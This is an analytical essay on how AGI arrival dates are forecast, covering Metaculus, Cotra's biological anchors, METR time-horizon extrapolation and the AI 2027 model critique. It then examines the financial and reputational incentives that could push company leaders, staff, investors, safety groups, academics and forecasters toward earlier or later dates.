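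Forecasters rely most on judgement for the years beyond the existing data. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups allow about two decades between an AI that can do a day's programming and one that outperforms top professionals at every desk job. They could have good reasons, since software tasks with clear goals are a small part of office work. But no trend line covers those two decades, so someone who wanted to believe in an earlier or later date could easily do so.

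### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. For a question about a date, each user draws a probability distribution over future years, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This keeps old opinions from holding back the result, but it also gives extra influence to users who keep returning to the question. A user who entered 2070 five years ago and lost interest now counts for little. The users who return are probably the people who find AGI most exciting or most frightening, which would be a selection effect.

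The site has two main questions about AGI. One is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass an easier Turing test and some academic tests, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other is about a stronger system, which must pass the two-hour adversarial Turing test, show broad knowledge and programming skill, and assemble a complicated model car. Hadshar places the tournament's "advanced AI" between the two.

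When the tournament closed in October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak version and 2040 for the strong one. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032, from about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. The date reported as "the Metaculus date for AGI" can therefore differ by about four years depending on which question is chosen. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money market, that gives a 50% chance by 2030.

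Metaculus rewards honest forecasts with a scoring rule based on logarithms. Take a simple yes-or-no question and suppose a user believes that the probability is *p* but enters *q*. Her expected score is

p · ln(q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. If she believes there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and enters 40% to sound bolder, her expected score falls by about 0.09. She can't gain points on average by exaggerating in either direction.

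Forecasters receive their points only when the question resolves. If a reward loses 5% of its appeal with each year of waiting, a reward 20 years away has 36% of the appeal of the same reward today. But attention, agreement from friends and a reputation for boldness or good sense come immediately. Nobody has a track record on human-level AI yet, so other users can't tell which forecasters deserve more weight on that question.

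The weakness differs somewhat between early and late forecasts. By 2030 everyone will be able to see whether a confident forecast of 2029 failed, even if the question stays open. A confident forecast of 2070 can't be shown wrong for decades unless human-level AI arrives first. If it does, and changes the world as much as some people expect, the forecaster may care little about a poor score on a forecasting website.

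### Biological anchors

Models calculate a date from several guesses about the factors that determine it. The most influential early example was the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. No such AI existed to measure, so she used biology as a guide. A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10^41. For her other estimates, which mostly fell between these two, she used the size of the brain or the genome to gauge how large an artificial neural network would have to be and how much training it would need. She then weighted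 each estimate.

Next she projected three trends. Computation gets cheaper, better algorithms need less of it, and companies become willing to spend more. If *R* is the computation required, *C* is what developers can afford now, and *h*, *a* and *s* are the yearly gains from hardware, algorithms and spending, all in factors of ten, the waiting time is roughly

years = log₁₀(R / C) / (h + a + s)

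The forecast date depends heavily on the inputs. To illustrate with round numbers that are not Cotra's, suppose training requires 10^10 times more computation than anyone can afford. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the amount required over the same period, and spending doubles every two years, the wait is about 26 years. If the amount required halves every year instead, the wait drops to about 17 years. With the original trends and a starting requirement 1,000 times larger, it rises to about 33 years.

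Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the tournament superforecasters' answers, the chances fell to about 3%, 20% and 61%, and the median moved to about 2080. The Institute kept Cotra's estimate of the required computation, so the whole difference came from expectations about the other inputs.

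Even a correct estimate of affordability would not quite give a date for AI. Cotra thought her model probably gave too high a chance of AI arriving in the first few years, when developers might lack data or time to test their systems, and too low a chance in the distant future, when somebody might have found a completely different approach. She was unsure which problem would matter more for dates 10 to 50 years away, so she treated the output as a rough timeline.

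Motivated reasoning could probably bias the biological anchors forecast most through the weights given to each anchor. The compute estimates based on a human lifetime of learning and on the whole of evolution differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and no experiment in 2020 could have settled which to use. A modeller who wanted to raise the alarm could have got an earlier date by putting more weight on the human lifetime, while one who feared looking like a crank could have got a later date by putting more on evolution. Because the weights are written down, readers can at least see them and try others, which they can't do with a bare "2050" from a survey.

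### Extrapolating time horizons

Newer forecasting models use direct measurements of AI systems, such as METR's time horizons. METR gives an AI system a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the length of a task to the system's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

To extrapolate it, a forecaster needs the horizon now, the horizon that would count as success and the time it takes to double:

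months = doubling time × log₂(target / current)

Suppose a system has a 16-hour horizon and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 125 times the current horizon, or about seven doublings. Starting from November 2026, the system would reach it in about 28 months (March 2029) if each doubling takes four months, or about 49 months (December 2030) if each takes seven.

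Forecasters have to choose which past period to extrapolate from. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. For the same seven doublings, these give about 31, 42 and 48 months. Recent data reflect current training methods, but a forecaster who uses a longer record is less likely to mistake an unusually fast year for a trend. Someone who already expects human-level AI soon may favour the recent data without noticing that they have made a choice.

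The date also depends on the required success rate. In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. Going from there to 2,000 hours takes more than nine doublings, or about 37 months at four months per doubling. Requiring 80% reliability therefore adds nine months to the example above.

The choice of target is harder to defend with data. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted a date for the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, but no measurement shows what time horizon it would need. When Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work to one, he removed about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the faster rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone.

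Naam's more basic objection is that benchmarks tend to leave out messy work with unclear goals, because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, a forecaster could predict every doubling correctly and still be wrong about when AI can do the job. Naam says OpenAI's internal data show that the gap between real tasks and the extrapolations grew between June and October 2026.

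### titotal's critique

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, became the best-known test of this kind of extrapolation. It estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's mathematics and code.

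titotal's main complaint concerned the shape of the curve. The model gave a large share of the probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for endlessly many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. A system that could only do tasks lasting a billionth of a second would reach that point on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks. titotal accepted that a curve can be useful over a short range even if it breaks down later, but thought the modellers had given very little reason for choosing this one. They had also fixed the 10% figure without allowing for any uncertainty.

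The supposedly exponential curve also grew faster than an exponential, because the model added a separate speed-up from AI helping with research. titotal ran that part of the model backwards in time and found that it made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the model's makers had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

Another objection is especially relevant to motives, because it shows that a reader could easily have mistaken a forecaster's personal judgement for the output of a calculation. The second, more complicated version of the model appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. titotal read the code and found that the simulation didn't use the curve, but a range of dates that each forecaster had entered for when AI would reach the required score. Lifland said that the curve had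 informed those ranges, but his went as late as January 2031, while the curve's range ended in early 2027.

titotal also drew six different curves through METR's data and gave each a plausible story. They reached a superhuman coder in anything from less than a year to about ten years, or never. With only 11 data points, the data couldn't choose between them.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the model had "important limitations and a few outright errors". With Lifland's inputs, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. It also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The poor result for 2022 came largely from a bug, and fixing it alone moved the date by about nine months.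 The group paid both critics $500.

The AI Futures Project defended its choice of curve and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability above its original 45%. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential at some point if such an AI is possible. The group also argued that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of the same planning and error-correction.

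The first argument shows at most that growth must eventually accelerate. It doesn't show that acceleration has already begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, and those assumptions produce the early date. The second argument could support acceleration sooner, but titotal doubts its premise. Today's systems learn from examples, and there are far more worked examples of an hour's programming than of a year's.

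The AI Futures Project and titotal also disagree about what such a model is good for. titotal objects to people making life decisions based on what he considers a shoddy toy model. The AI Futures Project answers that people would otherwise rely on "vibes" alone, and that using a model as well is better. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the next 20 years, even if she refuses to put a number on it.

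That is a good reason to build a rough model, but it doesn't make the model's date any more reliable. The errors don't show motivated reasoning either. Together they made the date too early, as one would expect if the team had looked less hard for mistakes that suited its views, but a handful of bugs could easily have that effect by chance. The team also paid critics to find mistakes, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting a favourite conclusion.

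### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The group replaced its old model in December 2025 and has changed the replacement several times since. The new model simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI systems combine to improve AI, including how better AI speeds up research. Its first major milestone is still the automated coder. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two ways to estimate when it will arrive, alongside time horizons.

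Their favourite is coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version, the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

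The calculation is easy to check, but today's uplift is much harder to estimate. The table changes only the uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two inputs.

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

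METR thought its own figures were too low, because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. His estimate of 2, which lies between METR's figures and theirs, is reasonable, but 1.7 or 2.5 would have been too.

He also points out that if employees always exaggerate their extra speed by the same proportion, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time calculated from two surveys. The speed multiplier in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the extra speed doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after he corrects for an unusually strong model. But the two figures aren't directly comparable because, according to the AI Futures Project, the first was a median from people selected for heavy use of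 Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, partly because he respects the views of Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship until revenue reaches the level they expect from a company with an automated coder. They have to guess that level, and they assume that revenue growth will slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold.

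Estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the answers in his head. That is some protection against choosing numbers to fit a conclusion, but it is hard to forget one's own timeline while estimating how fast AI is improving. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his.

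After running the model, each forecaster adjusts its output. In August Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because *AI 2027*'s predictions seemed to be coming true at about three-quarters of the expected speed. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. These adjustments are sensible, but they are also the last stage at which a forecaster's motives could influence the result. The forecasters publish both the model's output and their adjusted forecasts, so readers can see how large the adjustments are.

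### The November update

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again on 10 November 2026, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. They now focus on the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, a view they reached by comparing several methods.

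| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

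The February date needs the most caution. The forecasters kept only the very few simulation runs in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise, but if the surprise happened because the model is wrong, the remaining runs may be wrong too. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

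The figure of 1.7 depends heavily on a judgement. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, explains that METR used Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. The score had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The figure appears to come from 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, which is about 1.7. If AI were responsible for half of the extra speed, the result would be 1.45.

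The 1.9 could be wrong too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. At 1.1, AI would barely be speeding up progress. METR also concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this.

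Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

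Sarma and colleagues argue that the general movement towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it independently. The methods differ, but the people using them are less independent than this argument implies. Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, now works at METR, according to Mother Jones. The AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons and METR's report on Anthropic, and Kokotajlo chose one of the model's inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. Forecasters on LEAP and Metaculus can read all of this before they make a forecast. If METR's estimate is wrong, several of these dates will probably be wrong in the same direction.

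## Who gains from predicting early AI, and who gains from predicting late AI?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor published an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*. She knew the people she was criticising because she had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. She left the technical case against early dates mostly to the AI critic Gary Marcus and asked who benefits when people believe human-level AI is close.

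### Taylor's argument

Her argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Early dates attract money, because an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon.
2. Fear that a rival will get there first justifies spending even more.
3. People who expect AI soon often keep their reasons secret, so nobody else can check them.
4. The AI field punishes critics who say in public that AI is far away.
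5. Therefore the dates that the public hears are earlier than the evidence supports.

She used the Human Brain Project to support the first premise. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, predicted a simulated human brain by 2019. The EU backed the project with €1.3 billion, but there was no simulated brain in 2019. A bold date can evidently win a lot of money, but the example doesn't show how often it does, because applicants who made similar promises and got no funding are forgotten.

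For the second, Taylor used the Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese government launched in 1982 to build AI with massively parallel computers. It cost about $400 million, and most people consider it a failure. Taylor compared the fear of an "AI gap" to the Cold War missile gap, which she called a lie by the US Air Force. One reader objected that the source she linked described bad intelligence and politicians who exploited it, which is not quite the same as a lie. People who warn that China is about to build AGI may likewise believe what they say.

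In response to the third premise, several readers said secrecy could be reasonable, since physicists who suspected that an atomic bomb was possible had good reasons not to discuss it openly. But outsiders tend to assume that a secret reason is a good one. According to one commenter, the public justification for the American Space Shuttle didn't make sense, so the Soviet Union inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which a forecaster publishes her whole timeline and says what share of it depends on arguments she won't reveal. Readers still couldn't check those arguments, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

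Taylor's historical example for the fourth premise was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom AI researchers shunned after he argued in 1965 that their techniques could not produce general intelligence. Her modern example was from 2018, when Marcus tweeted that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to agree with him, and the AI professor Zachary Lipton criticised Marcus for claiming credit. Lipton politely commented under Taylor's essay that she had left out some context, and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus, who could be quite rosy about it. The example therefore doesn't show the field punishing a sceptic, since Lipton was the more sceptical of the two and was disputing who had said something first.

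### Could the same method convict the other side?

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known objection in the comments. He agreed that businesses are probably too optimistic about dates, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked in nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were professors, so business motives couldn't explain much of what they believed. He also disliked the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor replied that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff realised he was lying, only that he ran a pyramid scheme.

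Alexander's main point was that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay to prove a bias towards long timelines, or towards Democrats or Republicans. If the same method can be used to find any bias, its findings shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying. She said courts still hear cases even though a lawyer could argue for anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. She also saw nothing wrong with describing the pressures on only one side, just as someone might usefully study how one political party markets itself.

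Taylor's reply about courts is good as far as it goes, but a court hears the defence before it reaches a verdict. In the same exchange, she also conceded that pressure to hold mainstream opinions could favour medium or long timelines. Other readers then argued part of the opposite case, that people have motives to predict late AI. One said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, and that those who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier hype, were afraid of losing their credibility and money again. Another pointed out that researchers can get most of the funding without the embarrassment by saying that AGI is far away but narrow AI will transform the economy.

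Sarah Constantin, a science writer who sympathised with Taylor, took up Alexander's point about nonprofits. She argued that nonprofits and academics have even more incentive than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because they sell knowledge and advice. A think tank does well when people believe that something carries great opportunities and risks and that they need guidance. This incentive is real, but it favours calling AI important more than calling it imminent, because institutes can also advise on distant risks. Plenty of them already advise governments about the climate in 2080.

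Six years later Constantin returned to the thread and wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. The "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been directionally correct in 2019 that people underrated it, she wrote, though she thought that "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming and that some boosters had made bad arguments. Taylor had cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, to show how much the distortion mattered. The ten years end in 2029, so the executives could still be wrong about AGI, but they no longer seem to have been taken in by a scam.

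### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have the most obvious reason to give early dates. They need money for computing power years before it pays for itself, and an investor who thinks AGI is three years away will pay more than one who thinks it is 30 years away. They also need to recruit people who could work anywhere.

The table gives their forecast dates as reported in 2026. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, compiled Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's in May, and Tom's Guide reported Demis Hassabis's latest in October. The financial details for Hassabis come from *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), in the Brazilian business publication Exame. The details for Altman and Amodei come from *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo.

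| Leader | Forecast | Financial context |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | "Superintelligence" as early as 2028 | OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI better than people at almost everything, not much after 2027 | Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November 2026 |

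Amodei may have made his prediction earlier than it appears. The Free Press Journal mentions a very similar prediction, of two to three years, that he made at Davos in January 2025. NDTV also quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, as expecting AI smarter than any human "within two years", a prediction he made in 2024.

Anthropic's listing shows how large the incentive can be. According to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), investors paid $83 a share, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at that price, or roughly $270 million per founder if they sold equal amounts. If a better opinion of Anthropic among investors raised its valuation by 1%, the company would be worth about $15 billion more.

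Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity and will owe much of that even if demand falls short. Its revenue growth has slowed, from about 145% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third, based on figures in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). As growth slows, a company depends more on what investors expect of its future products.

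All this documents the incentive, but it doesn't show that any leader shortened a date because of it. Hassabis's dates show why timing alone can't settle the matter. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away. By May 2026, the month Isomorphic announced its funding, he was saying 2029 or 2030. The funding could explain the change, but so could the improvement in AI agents over those months, which is the reason he gives. In August he gave up the daily management of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and in October he moved his date earlier again. The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about what he said earlier in the year, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

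Leaders can also gain from late dates. A company head who says AGI is two years away invites politicians to ask why he should be allowed to build it. A late date keeps regulators calm and reassures customers' employees, and a leader who names 2045 won't have to explain a missed deadline. A leader could also avoid dates and talk about how large the effects will be. On its listing page, Anthropic quotes a passage from the founders' letter in which they say, without naming a year, that AI could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Companies selling shares have good reason to be careful with dated promises, because investors can sue over misleading ones.

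Some of what leaders say and do goes against their interests. Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Goel also reports a warning that the company's public positions on safety and regulation could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". These warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed to investors, and warning that a product may be too powerful also works as advertising.

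Anthropic's loss of a contract is harder to explain as advertising. Marcus recounts in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that Amodei refused to let the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control, and that Hegseth went to Altman instead. The refusal was not about timelines, but it counts against the view that money decides everything Amodei says. Hassabis's record is more mixed. In October he warned the industry of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards, but he also says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", a position that suits his employer.

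### Staff with equity

An engineer with shares in an AI company gains when the share price rises, just as its founders do, but she can't do much to raise it. If Altman tells a summit that superintelligence may be two years away, investors listen, whereas an engineer who writes "2029" in an anonymous survey doesn't affect the price. She therefore has little financial reason to give a forecast she privately disbelieves.

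An employee of an AI company may have a motive to believe that AGI will arrive early. If she turned down other jobs for stock that she can't sell yet, it is pleasant to think that the company is about to build the most valuable product in history. But she may also expect AGI to make her skills worthless, and then a late date would be more comforting. Nobody can say which date she would rather believe in without knowing her finances and temperament.

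Even staff who work on safety are paid large sums. In the discussion of a 2025 essay by the founders of the AI startup Mechanize, a commenter, Thomas Kwa, put the starting salary of a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies dangerous capabilities, at $310,000 to $460,000. He guessed that equity added another $500,000. If he is right, about half of an ordinary researcher's pay there could depend on the value of the company's shares.

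Employers also influence what staff can publish. In the same discussion, the commenter fergusq described *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft paper about early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4, as advertising. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, asked in reply whether Microsoft would have published a report by its own employees arguing that GPT-4's abilities were just superficial tricks. If it wouldn't have, this selection effect would lead the public to hear too many early dates from company researchers, even if every researcher reasoned perfectly. Bouchard gives no example of a company suppressing such a report, so this is only a plausible guess for now.

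### Investors

Investors who own shares in AI companies gain when other people become more optimistic, and those about to buy gain when other people become less so. The same investor can go from one position to the other within a week. KRCU reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor in Anthropic, told a conference three days before the company's shares began trading that the listing was one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. He was praising something he already owned, as investors often do, but he was talking about the company's value and didn't give a date for AGI.

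Predictions of early AGI may also do less for share prices than critics assume. In late October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. By mid-November the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% from early October. In those same weeks Hassabis and the AI Futures Project both moved their forecasts earlier. Investors were worrying about debt, the cost of computing and whether the spending would pay off. Perhaps prices would have fallen further without the early forecasts, but optimism about AGI didn't prevent the decline.

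### Safety organisations

For a group that warns about AI, an early date makes the work urgent. Donors have less reason to wait, politicians have less excuse to delay, and young researchers may drop other careers to help. But a late date sounds moderate, which helps with officials and journalists, and it gives the group decades of work before anyone can call the warnings false.

How much a group gains from an early date depends on what it is asking for. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines* she argues that most changes in forecasts make no difference to a strong proposal, and that hers holds up whatever the date. She would still attract more attention if AGI were due next year, but she could still make her case if it were due in 2050. She thinks people discuss timelines so much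 because they want to have the "right" answer and because it feels like a game. Those motives could lead someone to predict an early date or a late one.

Marcus has a different complaint about the campaigners who say AGI is near. He thinks most of them mean well and wanted to slow AI down, but gave the companies free publicity by proclaiming that language models were about to change the world. Because the campaigners seemed independent, he argues, officials believed them, and the White House came to see the technology as vital to the nation's survival. He says this made the companies rich on a promise they hadn't kept, encouraged governments to use unreliable systems in war, and drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography. He fears that people may ignore the warning if true AGI does arrive one day. But he also says that even 10 or 20 years would not be a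 lot of time to prepare.

This criticism is about the consequences of the campaigners' early forecasts, which could have done all of that harm even if they were accurate. Marcus also doesn't show how much of the companies' growth came from the warnings. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year by September 2026, presumably because they found its product useful. But if he is right, that is evidence against the idea that campaigners choose early dates strategically, because a strategist who wanted to slow AI down would have noticed that the dates were speeding it up. The companies would benefit from early dates that other people supply for free.

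### MIRI and Mechanize

The most detailed public argument over who has the stronger financial motive is about the danger of AI rather than its date. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which openly works to speed AI up. Nick Laing, commenting on the essay on a forum for effective altruists, put "accelerationist" AI companies in the same category as tobacco companies, which he was happy to suspect of motivated reasoning.

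Bouchard replied in the thread under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the suspicion applied to both sides. According to Bouchard, MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was extremely low. Bouchard thought the two would find it hard to use their skills elsewhere, while the founders of Mechanize could easily move into safety research, which would give MIRI the stronger motive.

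Kwa, a former MIRI intern, disagreed. He said that these salaries were not large by the standards of the AI industry, and that Matthew Barnett, one of the essay's three authors, would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another commenter noted that Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could go back for more money. Someone else guessed that a public endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to a leading AI company. That figure is pure speculation, but to find out how money might influence a person's belief, one does have to compare what he earns now with what he would earn after changing his mind.

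On this view, Barnett has more to lose. If he decided that AI was too dangerous to accelerate, he would have to give up a possible fortune. Yudkowsky might lose his salary by deciding that AI was safe, but he could probably replace it. He also wrote in the thread that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

Barnett accepted part of this, calling the claim that money influences Yudkowsky's views very weak but the same claim about himself more plausible. But he had publicly argued against fears about AI since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky's record is similar. In 2001 he told his institute's main financial backer that making AI safe might be a serious problem, even though the backer had been paying for rapid progress. In the early 2020s he changed direction again and declared that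 technical safety work would not finish in time.

If someone held a view before there was money in it, the money can't have caused the view. It could still keep them from abandoning the view later, so these histories are only a partial defence. One commenter added that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and that people will accept real losses to keep a consistent story about themselves. Showing that Barnett could earn more by writing fewer essays would therefore do little to clear him of motivated reasoning.

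Neither side of this dispute gains much from predicting a particular year, but both would lose if people decided that AI was a minor technology. A commenter, David T, made this point about money, saying that the real gap in earnings was between people with strong views on AI and people with strong views on malaria or factory farming. If he is right, MIRI and Mechanize have the same financial reason to think AI is important, and money can't explain their disagreements.

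### Academics and professional sceptics

A professor who says AI is close can ask for a larger grant, as Markram did for simulating the brain. One who says it is far away protects the field from another collapse in funding and avoids the disapproval of colleagues who think talk of AGI is unserious. The balance between these pressures changes over time. In the 1960s, Dreyfus's doubts hurt him professionally. By 2018, some of the most famous people in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks, were saying publicly that AGI was a long way off, without harming their reputations.

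Academics have another reason to doubt early dates, besides grants. If a machine can soon do original research, a lifetime of expertise loses much of its value. Many people would rather not believe that, and a forecast of 2070 is comfortable for someone who plans to retire in 2045 because their career would be over by then. This is a supposition about what professors feel, and it is no better documented than the supposition that stock options influence engineers' forecasts.

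Professional sceptics earn attention by contradicting the companies. Newspapers want a critical voice in their stories about AI, and a critic who announced that AGI was three years away would lose that role and some of his readers. LeCun once challenged Marcus to stop "making a career" of criticising deep learning without proposing practical alternatives, though he then admitted that a person doesn't need an alternative to criticise. Marcus has repeatedly pointed out that he identified the weaknesses of deep learning years before others did. Someone whose reputation depends on those weaknesses is likely to be slow to notice when engineers fix them.

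A famous sceptic who moves to an early date gets far more coverage than a believer who repeats one. The case against Marcus's sincerity also has the same weakness as the case against Yudkowsky's, because by his own account Marcus has been making these criticisms since 2001, long before they had much of an audience. Readers can check his reasons on the newest systems without knowing anything about his career. In 2025 he listed failures of language models at counting letters, following the rules of chess and reasoning about cause and effect, and argued that nobody would fix them all within two or three years.

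### Professional forecasters

A striking forecast can make a forecaster famous. In the weeks after *AI 2027* came out, its team reported that almost a million people had visited the webpage and 166,000 had watched one of the team's interviews. Team members also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A report that put the same events in 2060 would not have drawn as much attention. These rewards for predicting an early date are well documented, but they came after the forecast, and few forecasts of any kind get such attention.

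Forecasters whose clients are governments or large companies may gain more from caution. They depend on a reputation for good judgement, and a client is unlikely to drop them for saying that the next few years will look much like the last few. Documents showing this pressure are hard to find, because clients rarely thank a forecaster in writing for a cautious forecast.

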